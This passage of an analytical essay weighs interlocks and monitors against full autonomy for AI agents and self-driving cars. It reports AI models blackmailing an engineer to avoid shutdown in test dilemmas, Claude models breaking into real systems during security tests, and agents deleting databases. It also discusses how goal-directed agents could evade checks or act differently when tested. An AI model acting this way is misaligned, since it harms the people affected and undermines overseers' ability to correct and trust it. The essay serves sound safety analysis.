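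Guaranteed Safe AI has the same difficulty, because a proof covers only what the model and the specification include. Engineers can model the positions and forces of a robot arm, but to prove that a biology experiment or a political message is safe, they would need to model much of biology or society. Supporters reply that engineers can begin where good models exist, and that AI can help write larger ones that people can inspect. That may make the method much more widely applicable, but if the model leaves out a danger, a proof based on it will not reveal the omission.

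It is also hard to tell whether a broad specification is working. The essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* compares AI with commercial aviation, which has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Airlines reached that record over decades by tracking one outcome, whether the aircraft landed safely. A general AI system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can, so it has no single outcome to track.

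A check may not need an exact definition of harm. A well-known 2017 illustration of the alignment problem described a machine that was told to fill a cauldron and flooded the room, because more water slightly raised the chance that the cauldron was full. In the 2023 discussion of Karnofsky's prediction, a commenter pointed out that language models don't behave like this. They usually understand what a person means by a short instruction, including what the person left unsaid. A reviewer model can therefore apply a policy about sending passwords to untrusted destinations even though nobody has defined "untrusted" for every case.

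But this reply helps agents as much as interlocks. If a model understands "don't do anything destructive" well enough to enforce it on another system, it probably understands the rule well enough to follow it. The premise is therefore strongest for dose limits and braking distances. It gives an interlock only a small advantage when the interlock has to judge anything a general agent might do.

### Few actions, long sequences

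A check that can only pass or block an action cannot do much by itself. An agent with 20 possible commands can combine them in about 10 trillion ways over ten steps, and its developers can examine only a tiny share of those sequences. The check has two possible outputs at each step, and a wrong choice can only let through a harmful action that someone else proposed or block a useful one.

The few outputs can hide a problem, because a harmful plan may consist of steps that each look acceptable. Suppose one doctor prescribes 3 grams of paracetamol a day and another prescribes a cold remedy that contains 2 grams. Both orders pass a check with a 4-gram limit, but the patient takes 5 grams. Small risks add up in the same way. If a check passes any action with no more than a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and an agent takes 1,000 independent actions at that limit, the chance that at least one causes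 harm is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The obvious remedy is to keep a running total. A prescribing system can add up the paracetamol from every order, and a monitor can cap the total risk an agent takes during a task. This works when the harm adds up in a measurable way, but if it depends on how the steps fit together, the check has to evaluate the whole plan and can no longer be simple.

Blocking also requires a safe state, and some tasks do not have one. The operator of a power grid has to match supply to demand continuously, so a monitor that refused every doubtful command could cause a blackout. The usual solution is a backup that keeps the grid stable until a person takes over. But the backup has to do a simplified version of the whole task, so its designers still have to decide what it should pursue and what matters most in an emergency, such as which districts lose power.

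Bounded AI tries to limit a whole system's actions in this way, but its supporters acknowledge that in what they call high-risk domains, the abilities that bring large benefits are hard to separate from those that could do unacceptable damage. They count self-driving cars, medical research and software for life-critical systems among these domains, so the proposal is least certain in the fields where people most want powerful AI. A model's limits can also change after training, since software that connects it to tools may give the combined system abilities the model alone lacked. The supporters only conjecture that a useful range of safe abilities exists.

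### Planning and the capability of the checker

Long-term planning matters for alignment because a system with a distant goal may find it useful to gain resources or avoid being switched off, whatever the goal is. An interlock evaluates one action at a time. The fighter-jet collision system, for example, looks only a few seconds ahead.

*Tools want to become agents*, a short online essay, argues that even a tool can lead to this problem. If someone asks a powerful tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal, the plan should make good use of every available resource, and the most useful resource may be the AI itself. For many goals, the best plan would therefore turn the tool into an agent with that goal. In the discussion that followed, a critic replied that a tool with a finite task stops when it finishes. The response was that a tool's suggestion isn't made safe by the tool stopping after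 it gives the suggestion.

This argument is weak against an interlock that returns only "pass" or "block", since it produces no plan. It is slightly stronger against one that also recommends alternatives, as AI Consult does. But even an interlock that does no planning may have to understand someone else's plan, and one that checks a very capable system may need to be very capable too.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, made a version of this point in his response to Karnofsky, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). When a chess program recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a search through billions of positions. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted, and would have to trust the answer.

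In many tasks, though, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Yudkowsky mentions that it took about 30 years to establish that 20 moves are enough to solve any Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check a particular 20-move solution by turning the cube. So a weak checker may be enough where the result is visible and the test is easy, as with a cube or a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. A weak checker is unlikely to be enough for a new drug or a business strategy, whose effects appear later and depend on much that the checker does not know.

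Scientist AI is an attempt to make the checker highly capable without giving it goals. Part of the method is to weigh several explanations of the evidence by their probability instead of relying only on the most likely one. Suppose a guardrail assigns a 95% probability to an explanation under which an unfamiliar command is harmless, and 5% to one under which the command has a 40% chance of destroying data. The overall probability of harm is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, so the guardrail blocks the command if the limit is 1%. Using only the more likely explanation would have put the risk at zero.

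People disagree about whether a system like this would have no goals. Yudkowsky argued that "just give advice" sounds simple in English but is not simple to write as mathematics, because the program needs some measure for choosing the best report. If the measure is how well the user's beliefs match what happens, a gloomy forecast may score well by causing what it predicts. If the measure is how good the outcome is, a false report may score well because of what it leads the user to do.

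Bengio proposes training the model to explain data and answer questions about probability, with no reward for what happens after someone reads the answer. If the training works as intended, this removes the incentives in Yudkowsky's examples. An interlock that outputs a single probability also has less opportunity to influence people than an adviser that writes paragraphs. It is still unclear whether a model can learn to predict complicated human plans without learning anything that behaves like a goal, and evidence from small models would not settle this.

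Recent models have also made the checker's task harder in practice. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A check based on what an agent writes has less evidence to use when the agent writes out less of its reasoning. Lindsey's team is therefore working on methods that inspect a model's internal activations.

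### Testing and training

Testers can plant dangers for an interlock to find. If it detects all of 300 planted dangers, it probably misses fewer than 1% of dangers of that kind. An agent is slower to test because most of its tasks contain no opportunity for serious harm. To show that it acts dangerously less than once in 10,000 ordinary tasks, testers would have to watch about 30,000 tasks without seeing a dangerous action. They can also create tempting situations for the agent, but those tests don't measure how often such situations arise in ordinary use.

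The interlock test's result holds only for dangers like the planted ones, and the range of possible dangers depends on what the interlock monitors. That range is limited for a camera that detects obstacles, but a reviewer of coding agents may have to judge almost anything people do with computers, so its test set is always incomplete.

Training has the same limitation, as an experiment at Anthropic illustrates. Researchers there had found that AI models sometimes did something seriously wrong in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

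| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in very similar dilemmas | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with responses that discuss ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 3 million tokens | About 1% |

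Examples of the right action had surprisingly little effect, even though they closely resembled the tests. Examples that included reasons did much better. In the advice examples, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet they worked as well as the larger set with about 1/28 of the text.

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests could produce good scores without improving the model's results in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, had a blackmail rate close to zero. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received such training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

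The experiment supports the case for interlocks in two ways. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems, such as vulnerability to a particular trick, and an interlock with a narrow task is closer to that situation than a general agent is. They also traced much of the original misbehaviour to safety training made up almost entirely of conversations, which had been good enough when people mainly used the models for chat but was no longer enough once the models began to act through software tools.

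But the experiment also gives some reason to think agents can be aligned. The advice examples and some fictional stories about well-behaved AIs improved conduct in situations very different from the training. In one test, a larger collection of stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the text had nothing to do with blackmail. A rate of 19% would still be unacceptable in any real deployment.

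*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, including deception and excessive agreement with the user. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so this is evidence about problems that researchers know how to measure. It supports the premise that testable errors are easier to fix, but that premise applies to an agent's testable errors as well as an interlock's.

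Alignment training still produces uneven results. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that it "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why. Two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on earlier. Seeing a model give the right answers during training is therefore not enough to determine what it learned from them.

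This matters for interlocks because a checker and an agent with the same early training may share a flaw in their values, as well as the correlated mistakes described earlier. A company can reduce that risk by using a different kind of checker, such as a fixed rule, but fixed rules cover only dangers someone has already defined.

### Keeping the decision with people

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argued in 2025 that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because the risk to people grows as users hand over more control. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People found the error by comparing different warning systems.

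The officers in this example could be a useful check because they had other sources of information and a reason to doubt the first one. Someone who approves an agent's commands often has only the text of the request, and most people in Anthropic's approval experiment let the dangerous command through. If people cannot check an answer, as with Yudkowsky's cancer protein, their approval adds little protection.

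Many interlocks do not leave the decision to a person. Yudkowsky cited this kind of software against Karnofsky's claim that programs normally make suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without the user's approval. Stability control is an interlock, and it would be useless if it had to wait for permission. The premise that a person decides therefore applies to warnings, and only weakly to blocks and interventions. The crash data also favoured the version that could brake over the one that only warned the driver.

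Mitchell and colleagues could reply that human control includes more than approving single actions, since people can still choose the task, set the limits, stop the system and answer for the result. An interlock leaves more of this control with people than end-to-end autonomy does, because the person or agent it checks keeps working within limits that someone else set. But when a model checks an agent, as in Auto-review, the premise that people keep this control can be false even though the product contains an interlock.

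### The case for aligning the agent itself

Some researchers conclude that agents themselves have to be aligned, whatever external checks are in place. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* describes the aim as robust and reasonable compliance. An AI should follow a detailed specification to the letter where it is clear. Where it is unclear, the AI should follow its spirit as an ordinary person would understand it, much as a jury applies common sense. It should do so even when someone hostile has written part of its input.

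The essay argues for an AI that complies with its specification over one that works out for itself what is best for humanity, and accepts that this has a real drawback. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not treat it as an attack. An AI that always complied with its specification could not overrule its chain of command in that way. Interlocks have the same drawback, since a fixed limit applies even in the rare case where breaking it would be right.

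In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why good behaviour under supervision may not be enough. He calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could successfully act against its developers in it. Developers can test an AI only where failure would be harmless, so they need its motivations to stay safe in situations they could not test. His plan begins with making the AI follow instructions on safe inputs, and most of the difficulty is in showing that it will also follow them on dangerous ones.

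The earlier formula for a block, e(1 − d), gives a simpler argument. At auto mode's detection rate of 89%, making the agent propose dangerous commands a tenth as often would reduce harm as much as raising the detection rate to 98.9%. Developers will often find it easier to improve both the agent and the detector than to perfect either one.

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, thought most language models in 2025 were pretty well aligned (evhub 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). He would probably have chosen the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of a typical person, but he was still very worried about future models.

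The most detailed outside assessments come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of alignment training and safeguards.

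The review was fairly lightweight, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although METR says it made no redactions. The judgement is consistent with how Anthropic built its own case. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

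A system that is safe because it cannot do much harm is safe for the same reason as a bounded one. METR's judgement therefore gives some support to the general idea behind interlocks. It also means that the good record of current agents is weak evidence that alignment training will be enough for stronger ones. The limit on what current agents can do is also temporary. In its later and better-informed *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

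### Accidents, misuse and misaligned goals

The case for interlocks is strongest for accidents, such as when a driver does not see a pedestrian or a doctor forgets a patient's other prescription. These errors do not depend on what the interlock can detect, so its detection rate in realistic tests is a reasonable guide to its performance in use. Nearly all the evidence from driving and medicine is about such accidents.

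A warning won't stop someone who misuses an AI to cause harm on purpose, and neither will an interlock that this person can switch off. A block can help if another party controls it, such as the company that runs the AI service, but the same request may be innocent or malicious. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* gives the example of a biology question that 90% of people ask for good reasons. Refusing would turn away nine legitimate users for every malicious one, who might find the information elsewhere. The essay therefore emphasizes detecting and investigating suspicious use more than refusal. Aligning the model with its user does not solve this problem either, and Gwern points out that people can misuse even a safe tool AI.

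A misaligned goal differs from both because the harm comes from what the system itself pursues, but it can be hard to tell from an accident. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to a list of criticisms reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. In an assessment published in September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in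 those four cases.

A test environment with no route to the internet would have prevented the break-ins under either explanation. The best argument for using simple limits to guard against misaligned goals is that they do not require anyone to know what the model was pursuing.

The earlier formula is less reliable for checks that have to recognise danger, because it treats e and d as independent. That is reasonable when errors are accidental. But an agent pursuing a goal that the check is meant to block may choose its actions according to what the check allows, and the detection rate measured on accidents will then be too high. Tests with planted dangers are also less informative if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its risk assessment. An interlock's success against an agent's mistakes may therefore be weak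 evidence of how it would perform against an agent with the wrong goal.

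## Why companies pursue full autonomy

In cars, companies have built far more interlocks than autonomous systems. In 2016 carmakers pledged to put automatic emergency braking in all new US vehicles by 2025, and they met the pledge early, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Statement on NHTSA’s Rejection of Automatic Emergency Braking Petition* (2024). The alliance is the carmakers' trade group, but a frequent opponent, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, also reports wide adoption. Its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) cites an NHTSA figure that 90% of new cars have some form of the technology. No law required automatic braking in 2016, although carmakers may have hoped that the pledge would discourage regulators from requiring it.

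New investment favours autonomy. The table compares emergency braking across the whole US industry with Waymo alone.

| | Emergency braking | Waymo's driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | About $1 billion over a decade | $16 billion of equity and $5 billion of debt in 2026 |
| Deployment | About 14 million new vehicles a year | About 4,000 vehicles in total |
| Next step | A stricter federal standard | 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 |

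The first investment figure comes from an Alliance for Automotive Innovation letter lobbying Congress, and it probably excludes the cost of the parts in each car. *Accelerating our global growth* (Waymo, 2026) gives the equity figure, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gives the debt and fleet figures. Waymo's money also pays for vehicles and daily operations, so the two sums aren't strictly comparable. The 14 million figure is based on assumed annual sales of about 16 million.

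Companies therefore still use interlocks, which they add cheaply to products they already sell. A smaller group of companies spends heavily on removing the human operator.

### What removing the driver is worth

Taxi drivers in the United States earn about $17 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. We can compare this with the value of an interlock, which depends on the cost of crashes. NHTSA's *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019* put the economic cost of that year's crashes at $340 billion, including medical care, repairs, lost work and traffic delays. The total was $1.37 trillion with the value of lost life and quality of life added. Americans drove about 3.26 trillion miles that year, so crashes cost about 10.4 cents a mile by the first figure and 42 cents by the second.

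Emergency braking would prevent about 12% of all crashes, by the earlier estimate. For a taxi that averages 15 miles an hour, the economic saving is

0.12 × $0.104 × 15 ≈ $0.19 an hour.

| Benefit | Economic value per hour | Value including lost quality of life | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No driver to pay | $17 | – | The fleet owner, and passengers if competition lowers fares |
| Crashes that emergency braking prevents | $0.19 | $0.76 | Insurers, other motorists and people who would have been hurt |
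| Crashes that Waymo's cars avoid, at 68% fewer | $1.06 | $4.28 | The fleet owner, its insurer and other road users |

Removing the driver saves a fleet owner $17 in pay, which the driver loses. That is about 90 times the economic saving from emergency braking and about 22 times the broader saving. It is also much larger than the value of Waymo's own safety record, so the owner would have a strong reason to remove the driver even if safety did not improve.

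The crash figures are rough because they are based on the average cost of all crashes. Front-to-rear crashes are usually milder than average, so the value of emergency braking is probably lower still.

The $17 overstates the company's net gain. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used state data to show that Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. If a human taxi driver's miles are 40% empty, 100 robotaxi miles include as many passenger miles as about 87 human-driven ones, and the saving falls to $14.80. If the sensors and computers add $70,000 to the price of a car that works 3,500 hours a year for five years, they cost another $4 an hour, which leaves about $10.80.

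Remote help offsets very little of the savings from removing the driver. The cars needed it 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 14 hours of driving. If each request took five minutes of work at $17 an hour, remote help would cost about 10 cents per hour of driving. The company must also pay staff to wait for requests and to clean and charge the cars, but it does not publish those costs.

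Private cars have no paid driver, so full autonomy doesn't save wages. For a car driven 13,000 miles a year, emergency braking saves about $160 in economic costs, but NHTSA estimated that people not directly involved in crashes bear about three-quarters of the economic costs of crashes, mainly through insurance premiums, taxes and delays. The buyer therefore receives only part of the benefit and may never notice it. Full autonomy would give the buyer an hour of free time on a long commute, which is much easier to sell.

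### Google's handover tests

Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, once planned a partly automated car. In an October 2015 progress report, Google described a test that began in 2012. Employees who volunteered drove a Lexus to the freeway, settled into a lane and turned on the automation for that part of their commute. They signed a form promising to pay attention the whole time, and they knew a camera was recording them.

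Many of Google's testers stopped paying attention anyway. One turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone while the car was travelling at 65 mph. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that testers had also napped and put on make-up, and that they found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. Google abandoned the feature and concentrated on cars that would not need a driver.

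Google's account gives examples but no rate of inattention or control group, and the company made it public after committing to driverless cars. But the inattention it describes is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument, and Uber's operator in Tempe behaved the same way. Other companies drew a different conclusion and kept partial automation, adding cameras to monitor the driver. In crash data, these systems have shown no clear benefit beyond that of the interlocks in the same cars.

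The tests explain why Google skipped partial automation, but not why it chose autonomy over an interlock, since a driver with emergency braking still does the driving. The labour calculation explains that choice better. Google did not make cars, so it had no product to add a braking feature to, and a taxi service offered a much larger market.

### Time spent waiting for approval

Removing a person can also make the work faster. Anthropic reported that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. If the whole gain came from no longer waiting for approvals, those waits had been taking up a fifth of users' working time. That explanation is probably too simple, because users chose the mode themselves, and those with the most work for agents may have adopted it first. The GitHub data also showed that an increase in pull requests does not bring a proportional increase in finished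 products.

Gwern uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to explain why the pressure to remove people grows. If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, speeding up the rest can at most double the overall speed. In the example below, the time a person takes to approve a task stays the same while the AI gets faster.

| | AI's work | Approval | Increase in speed from removing approval |
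|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 minutes | 6 minutes | 10% |
| With an AI ten times as fast | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 100% |

A company that considers a 10% gain too small to justify the risk may decide differently when the gain is 100%, even though the person does the same job in both cases. Some work also can't be done with manual approval. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode and reviews the results in the morning. With manual approval, an agent could stop at its first request and wait until someone woke up.

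In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check was faster than people and also stopped far more of the dangerous commands. Companies can't count on the faster arrangement being safer elsewhere. A high-speed trading firm has an equally strong reason to remove people, but Gwern mentions Knight Capital, whose software lost a lot of money in 2012 before anyone could work out what was wrong.

### Liability, data and access

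Liability should only slightly discourage full autonomy if a fleet has few crashes, because the expected cost is small. After an ordinary crash, the driver's insurer usually pays. With no driver, the injured person will seek compensation from the company that runs the car. If Waymo's cars have 32% of the average crash rate, their remaining crashes cost about 50 cents an hour on the narrow measure and $2 on the broad one, well below the labour saving. The company also benefits directly from every crash it prevents, unlike the maker of an emergency brake.

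A rare, severe failure can cost a company much more than it would expect from the average, as Cruise found. Having a driver supervise the system does not fully protect the company either. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash with Autopilot on, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to avoid the middle category, as Google's tests did, but it is at least as good a reason to choose interlocks as to choose autonomy.

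Data collection is a weaker motive for pursuing full autonomy than it may seem. A robotaxi company can improve its software with recordings from its cars, but a carmaker can collect recordings over many more miles while customers drive their own cars. Driverless operation adds evidence of what the software does when nobody corrects it. This evidence is essential for improving an autonomous system, but a company needs it only if it has already decided to build one.

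Autonomy can help people who cannot drive, while an interlock is useless to them. Bozzella (2025), in *Written Testimony of John Bozzella*, told Congress on behalf of the carmakers that driverless vehicles could expand access for underserved communities. Access probably does not motivate much investment, though. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, describes a bill in Washington, DC, that would set a deadline for robotaxis to be wheelchair accessible. Lawmakers would have less reason to propose a deadline if they expected companies to provide enough accessible cars without one. The bill would also limit each operator to 200 vehicles and give ride-hail drivers the right to bargain collectively, so its supporters are evidently concerned about drivers losing income.

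### What investors are paying for

Waymo's February 2026 funding round valued the company at $126 billion. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue that month was $355 million. The valuation was about 355 times that revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect enormous growth.

At the end of 2025, Waymo was providing about 450,000 paid rides a week, at an implied price of about $15 each. If investors eventually value the company at five times revenue, it would need about $25 billion in revenue a year to support its valuation. That is about 32 million rides a week, or 64 times the 500,000 it provided weekly in November 2026. At the present number of trips per car, Waymo would need about 250,000 cars, compared with a planned fleet of 20,000.

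Waymo's valuation is weaker evidence of outside confidence than it looks, because Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Waymo's parent, was to supply $13 billion of the $16 billion. Still, no interlock offers a comparable commercial prospect. A carmaker adds emergency braking to a car it would have sold anyway, and the feature stops attracting customers once every rival has it.

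Investors' expectations can also lead a company to expand before there is enough demand. Hubbard found that Waymo's miles in California rose 18% in the third quarter of 2026 while its rides fell 3%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, but Waymo may also have been preparing for new areas or adjusting to a pause in freeway service.

### Gwern's argument for agents

In the essay on tool AI and agents, first published in 2016, Gwern makes an economic argument for agents that starts from what customers want. Someone who looks up directions wants to reach the destination and would rather not drive there. A tool leaves part of the job to a person, so an agent that does the whole job will be worth more unless it performs considerably worse.

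Human involvement may also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", people played with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, so the program was the interlock. Later, people chose among moves the program suggested. By Gwern's account, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from about 2007. This fits the earlier formula for a person reviewing a very accurate AI.

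Gwern's second argument is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. A medical researcher who can drop failing drugs halfway through a trial learns more from the same number of patients than one who must follow a fixed plan. Gwern adds a short proof. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which the agents that deleted databases had not learned. It also leaves out the effort of checking the agent.

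Software has developed much as Gwern's essay predicted. Leading language models now control how much they compute before answering, and they search the web and run code to improve their answers. Coding agents do work that autocomplete could not, and many of their users have stopped approving each step. Mistakes in software can often be undone, results come quickly, and few rules require a person to be present.

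The prediction has been less accurate in driving and medicine. Ten years after the essay appeared, nearly all new American cars have automatic emergency braking, while Waymo has about 4,000 robotaxis. In the MASAI trial, radiologists still read every mammogram. Gwern expected regulation, rare disasters and faults shared by a whole fleet to slow the shift to autonomy, but he did not say when it would overcome these obstacles. The forecast is therefore hard to refute, since any delay is consistent with it.

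One of the supporting examples in Gwern's essay is also weak. Gwern doubts that human pilots make airliners safer, since human error now causes most accidents. But accident records leave out the flights that pilots saved, so we can't use the share of accidents caused by pilots to work out how many there would be without pilots.

### The Turing Trap and so-so automation

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that companies have stronger reasons to replace people than they should. *The Turing Trap* (2022) distinguishes automation, which does a person's job, from augmentation, which helps the person do more. Workers whose skills remain necessary can bargain for a share of the gains. In the outcome Brynjolfsson calls the trap, workers replaced by AI lose that bargaining power, and the technology's owners can keep both the income and the political influence needed to protect it.

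He also argues that augmentation can create more value in the long run. If someone had automated every job in ancient Greece, people would have had plenty of leisure but no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of today's wealth comes from doing things that nobody could do before. The tax system nevertheless favours automation. If two companies each make a billion dollars, one with a thousand employees and the other with none, the first company and its workers pay payroll and income taxes that the second avoids.

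Gwern was predicting what companies will choose, while Brynjolfsson was judging whether that choice benefits everyone, so their claims are compatible. They differ more on how long people will have something to add. Brynjolfsson's evidence comes from a recent study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers, in which he, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI system that suggested replies raised the number of problems solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains among beginners. Augmentation was profitable there, but the study did not test an AI that answered customers alone, so it doesn't show whether the company would now prefer augmentation or full automation.

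Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo also worry about what they call "so-so" technologies, which replace workers without saving much. Automation reduces the demand for labour in the task it takes over, but it can raise demand for labour elsewhere, because lower costs leave customers with more to spend. If the saving is small, demand for labour in the automated task still falls a lot, while demand elsewhere rises only a little. Their examples include self-checkout machines, which hand part of the cashier's work to the customer.

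A robotaxi could be a so-so technology too. In the earlier example, the owner saved about $10.80 an hour before paying for cleaning, charging and waiting staff. If those cost $8 an hour, the owner would save less than $3, while the driver would still lose $17. But Waymo's cars also avoid crashes, a benefit worth about $4 an hour on the broad measure. A robotaxi could therefore benefit society even if it saved its owner little, provided its safety record held up. Other so-so technologies, such as an automated phone line that cannot solve the caller's problem, have no safety benefit to make up for their small savings.

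### The dispute over FMVSS 127

Companies also show what they want through the public positions they have to take on regulation. In 2021 Congress ordered a minimum standard for emergency braking, and in 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. According to NHTSA's summary, new cars and light trucks must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. They must also apply the brakes when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. Most manufacturers had until September 2029 to comply.

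The dispute since then, as told by Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, and in later announcements, has gone as follows:

- **June 2024.** The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and several manufacturers asked NHTSA to reconsider.
- **November 2024.** NHTSA accepted parts of their petitions but left the standard largely unchanged.
- **January 2025.** The alliance challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. Three days later, the new Trump administration ordered agencies to review recent rules.
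- **February 2025.** The court put the case on hold at the government's request.
- **November 2026.** NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032.

The delay is only a proposal, despite the title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal appears in the Federal Register. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

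Bozzella told Congress that the alliance supports an emergency braking mandate but objects to the way this one prescribes the technology. In its 2024 statement, the alliance predicted "aggressive and unpredictable braking". Braking distances give this objection some support. At 62 mph, a car that decelerates at 8 m/s² has to start braking about 1.7 seconds before impact to stop in time. A driver can often still steer around an obstacle 0.8 seconds before impact, so a system that meets the standard must sometimes brake before the driver has to steer. The designers will have to predict correctly whether the driver will steer in time.

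NHTSA also cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These results are weaker evidence for a delay, because manufacturers did not have to meet the standard until four years later. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* criticised the lawsuit and called for the strong performance requirements to stay.

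If each model year's cars would save about 360 lives over their time on the road, delaying the standard by two model years would mean up to 720 more deaths. The real number should be lower, because some cars will meet all or part of the standard early.

The same trade group asks for rules that would let companies sell more driverless cars. Manufacturers can apply for exemptions from standards written for cars with human drivers, but only for 2,500 vehicles a year. Bozzella asked Congress to raise the limit to 100,000 per manufacturer, to require a decision within a year and to replace differing state laws with a national framework.

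The government has moved to ease its rules for driverless cars. In June 2026 it proposed changing the brake standard so that highly automated cars without manual controls would no longer need a brake pedal, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. In July, Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) reports. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety finds it confusing that the government would speed up the rollout of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking, while delaying automatic braking for other cars.

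This contrast is weaker evidence of a preference for autonomy than it appears. An exemption lets a company sell something, while a mandate makes it spend money on every car. Companies commonly welcome the first and resist the second, whatever the technology. The government is also planning new rules as well as removing existing ones. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes work on new requirements for how driverless cars behave, and the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promises the first safety standards for their competence. If those standards are strict, the industry's response will be better evidence of whether it prefers autonomy.

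### Companies that chose otherwise

In 2019 Toyota was putting more resources into Guardian, its ambitious interlock, than into Chauffeur, its autonomous system. According to Digital Trends' *Toyota's Guardian system aims to help human drivers, not replace them*, Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said this was because full autonomy and public acceptance of it might take a long time, and until then Toyota had a moral obligation to use the technology to save as many lives as possible.

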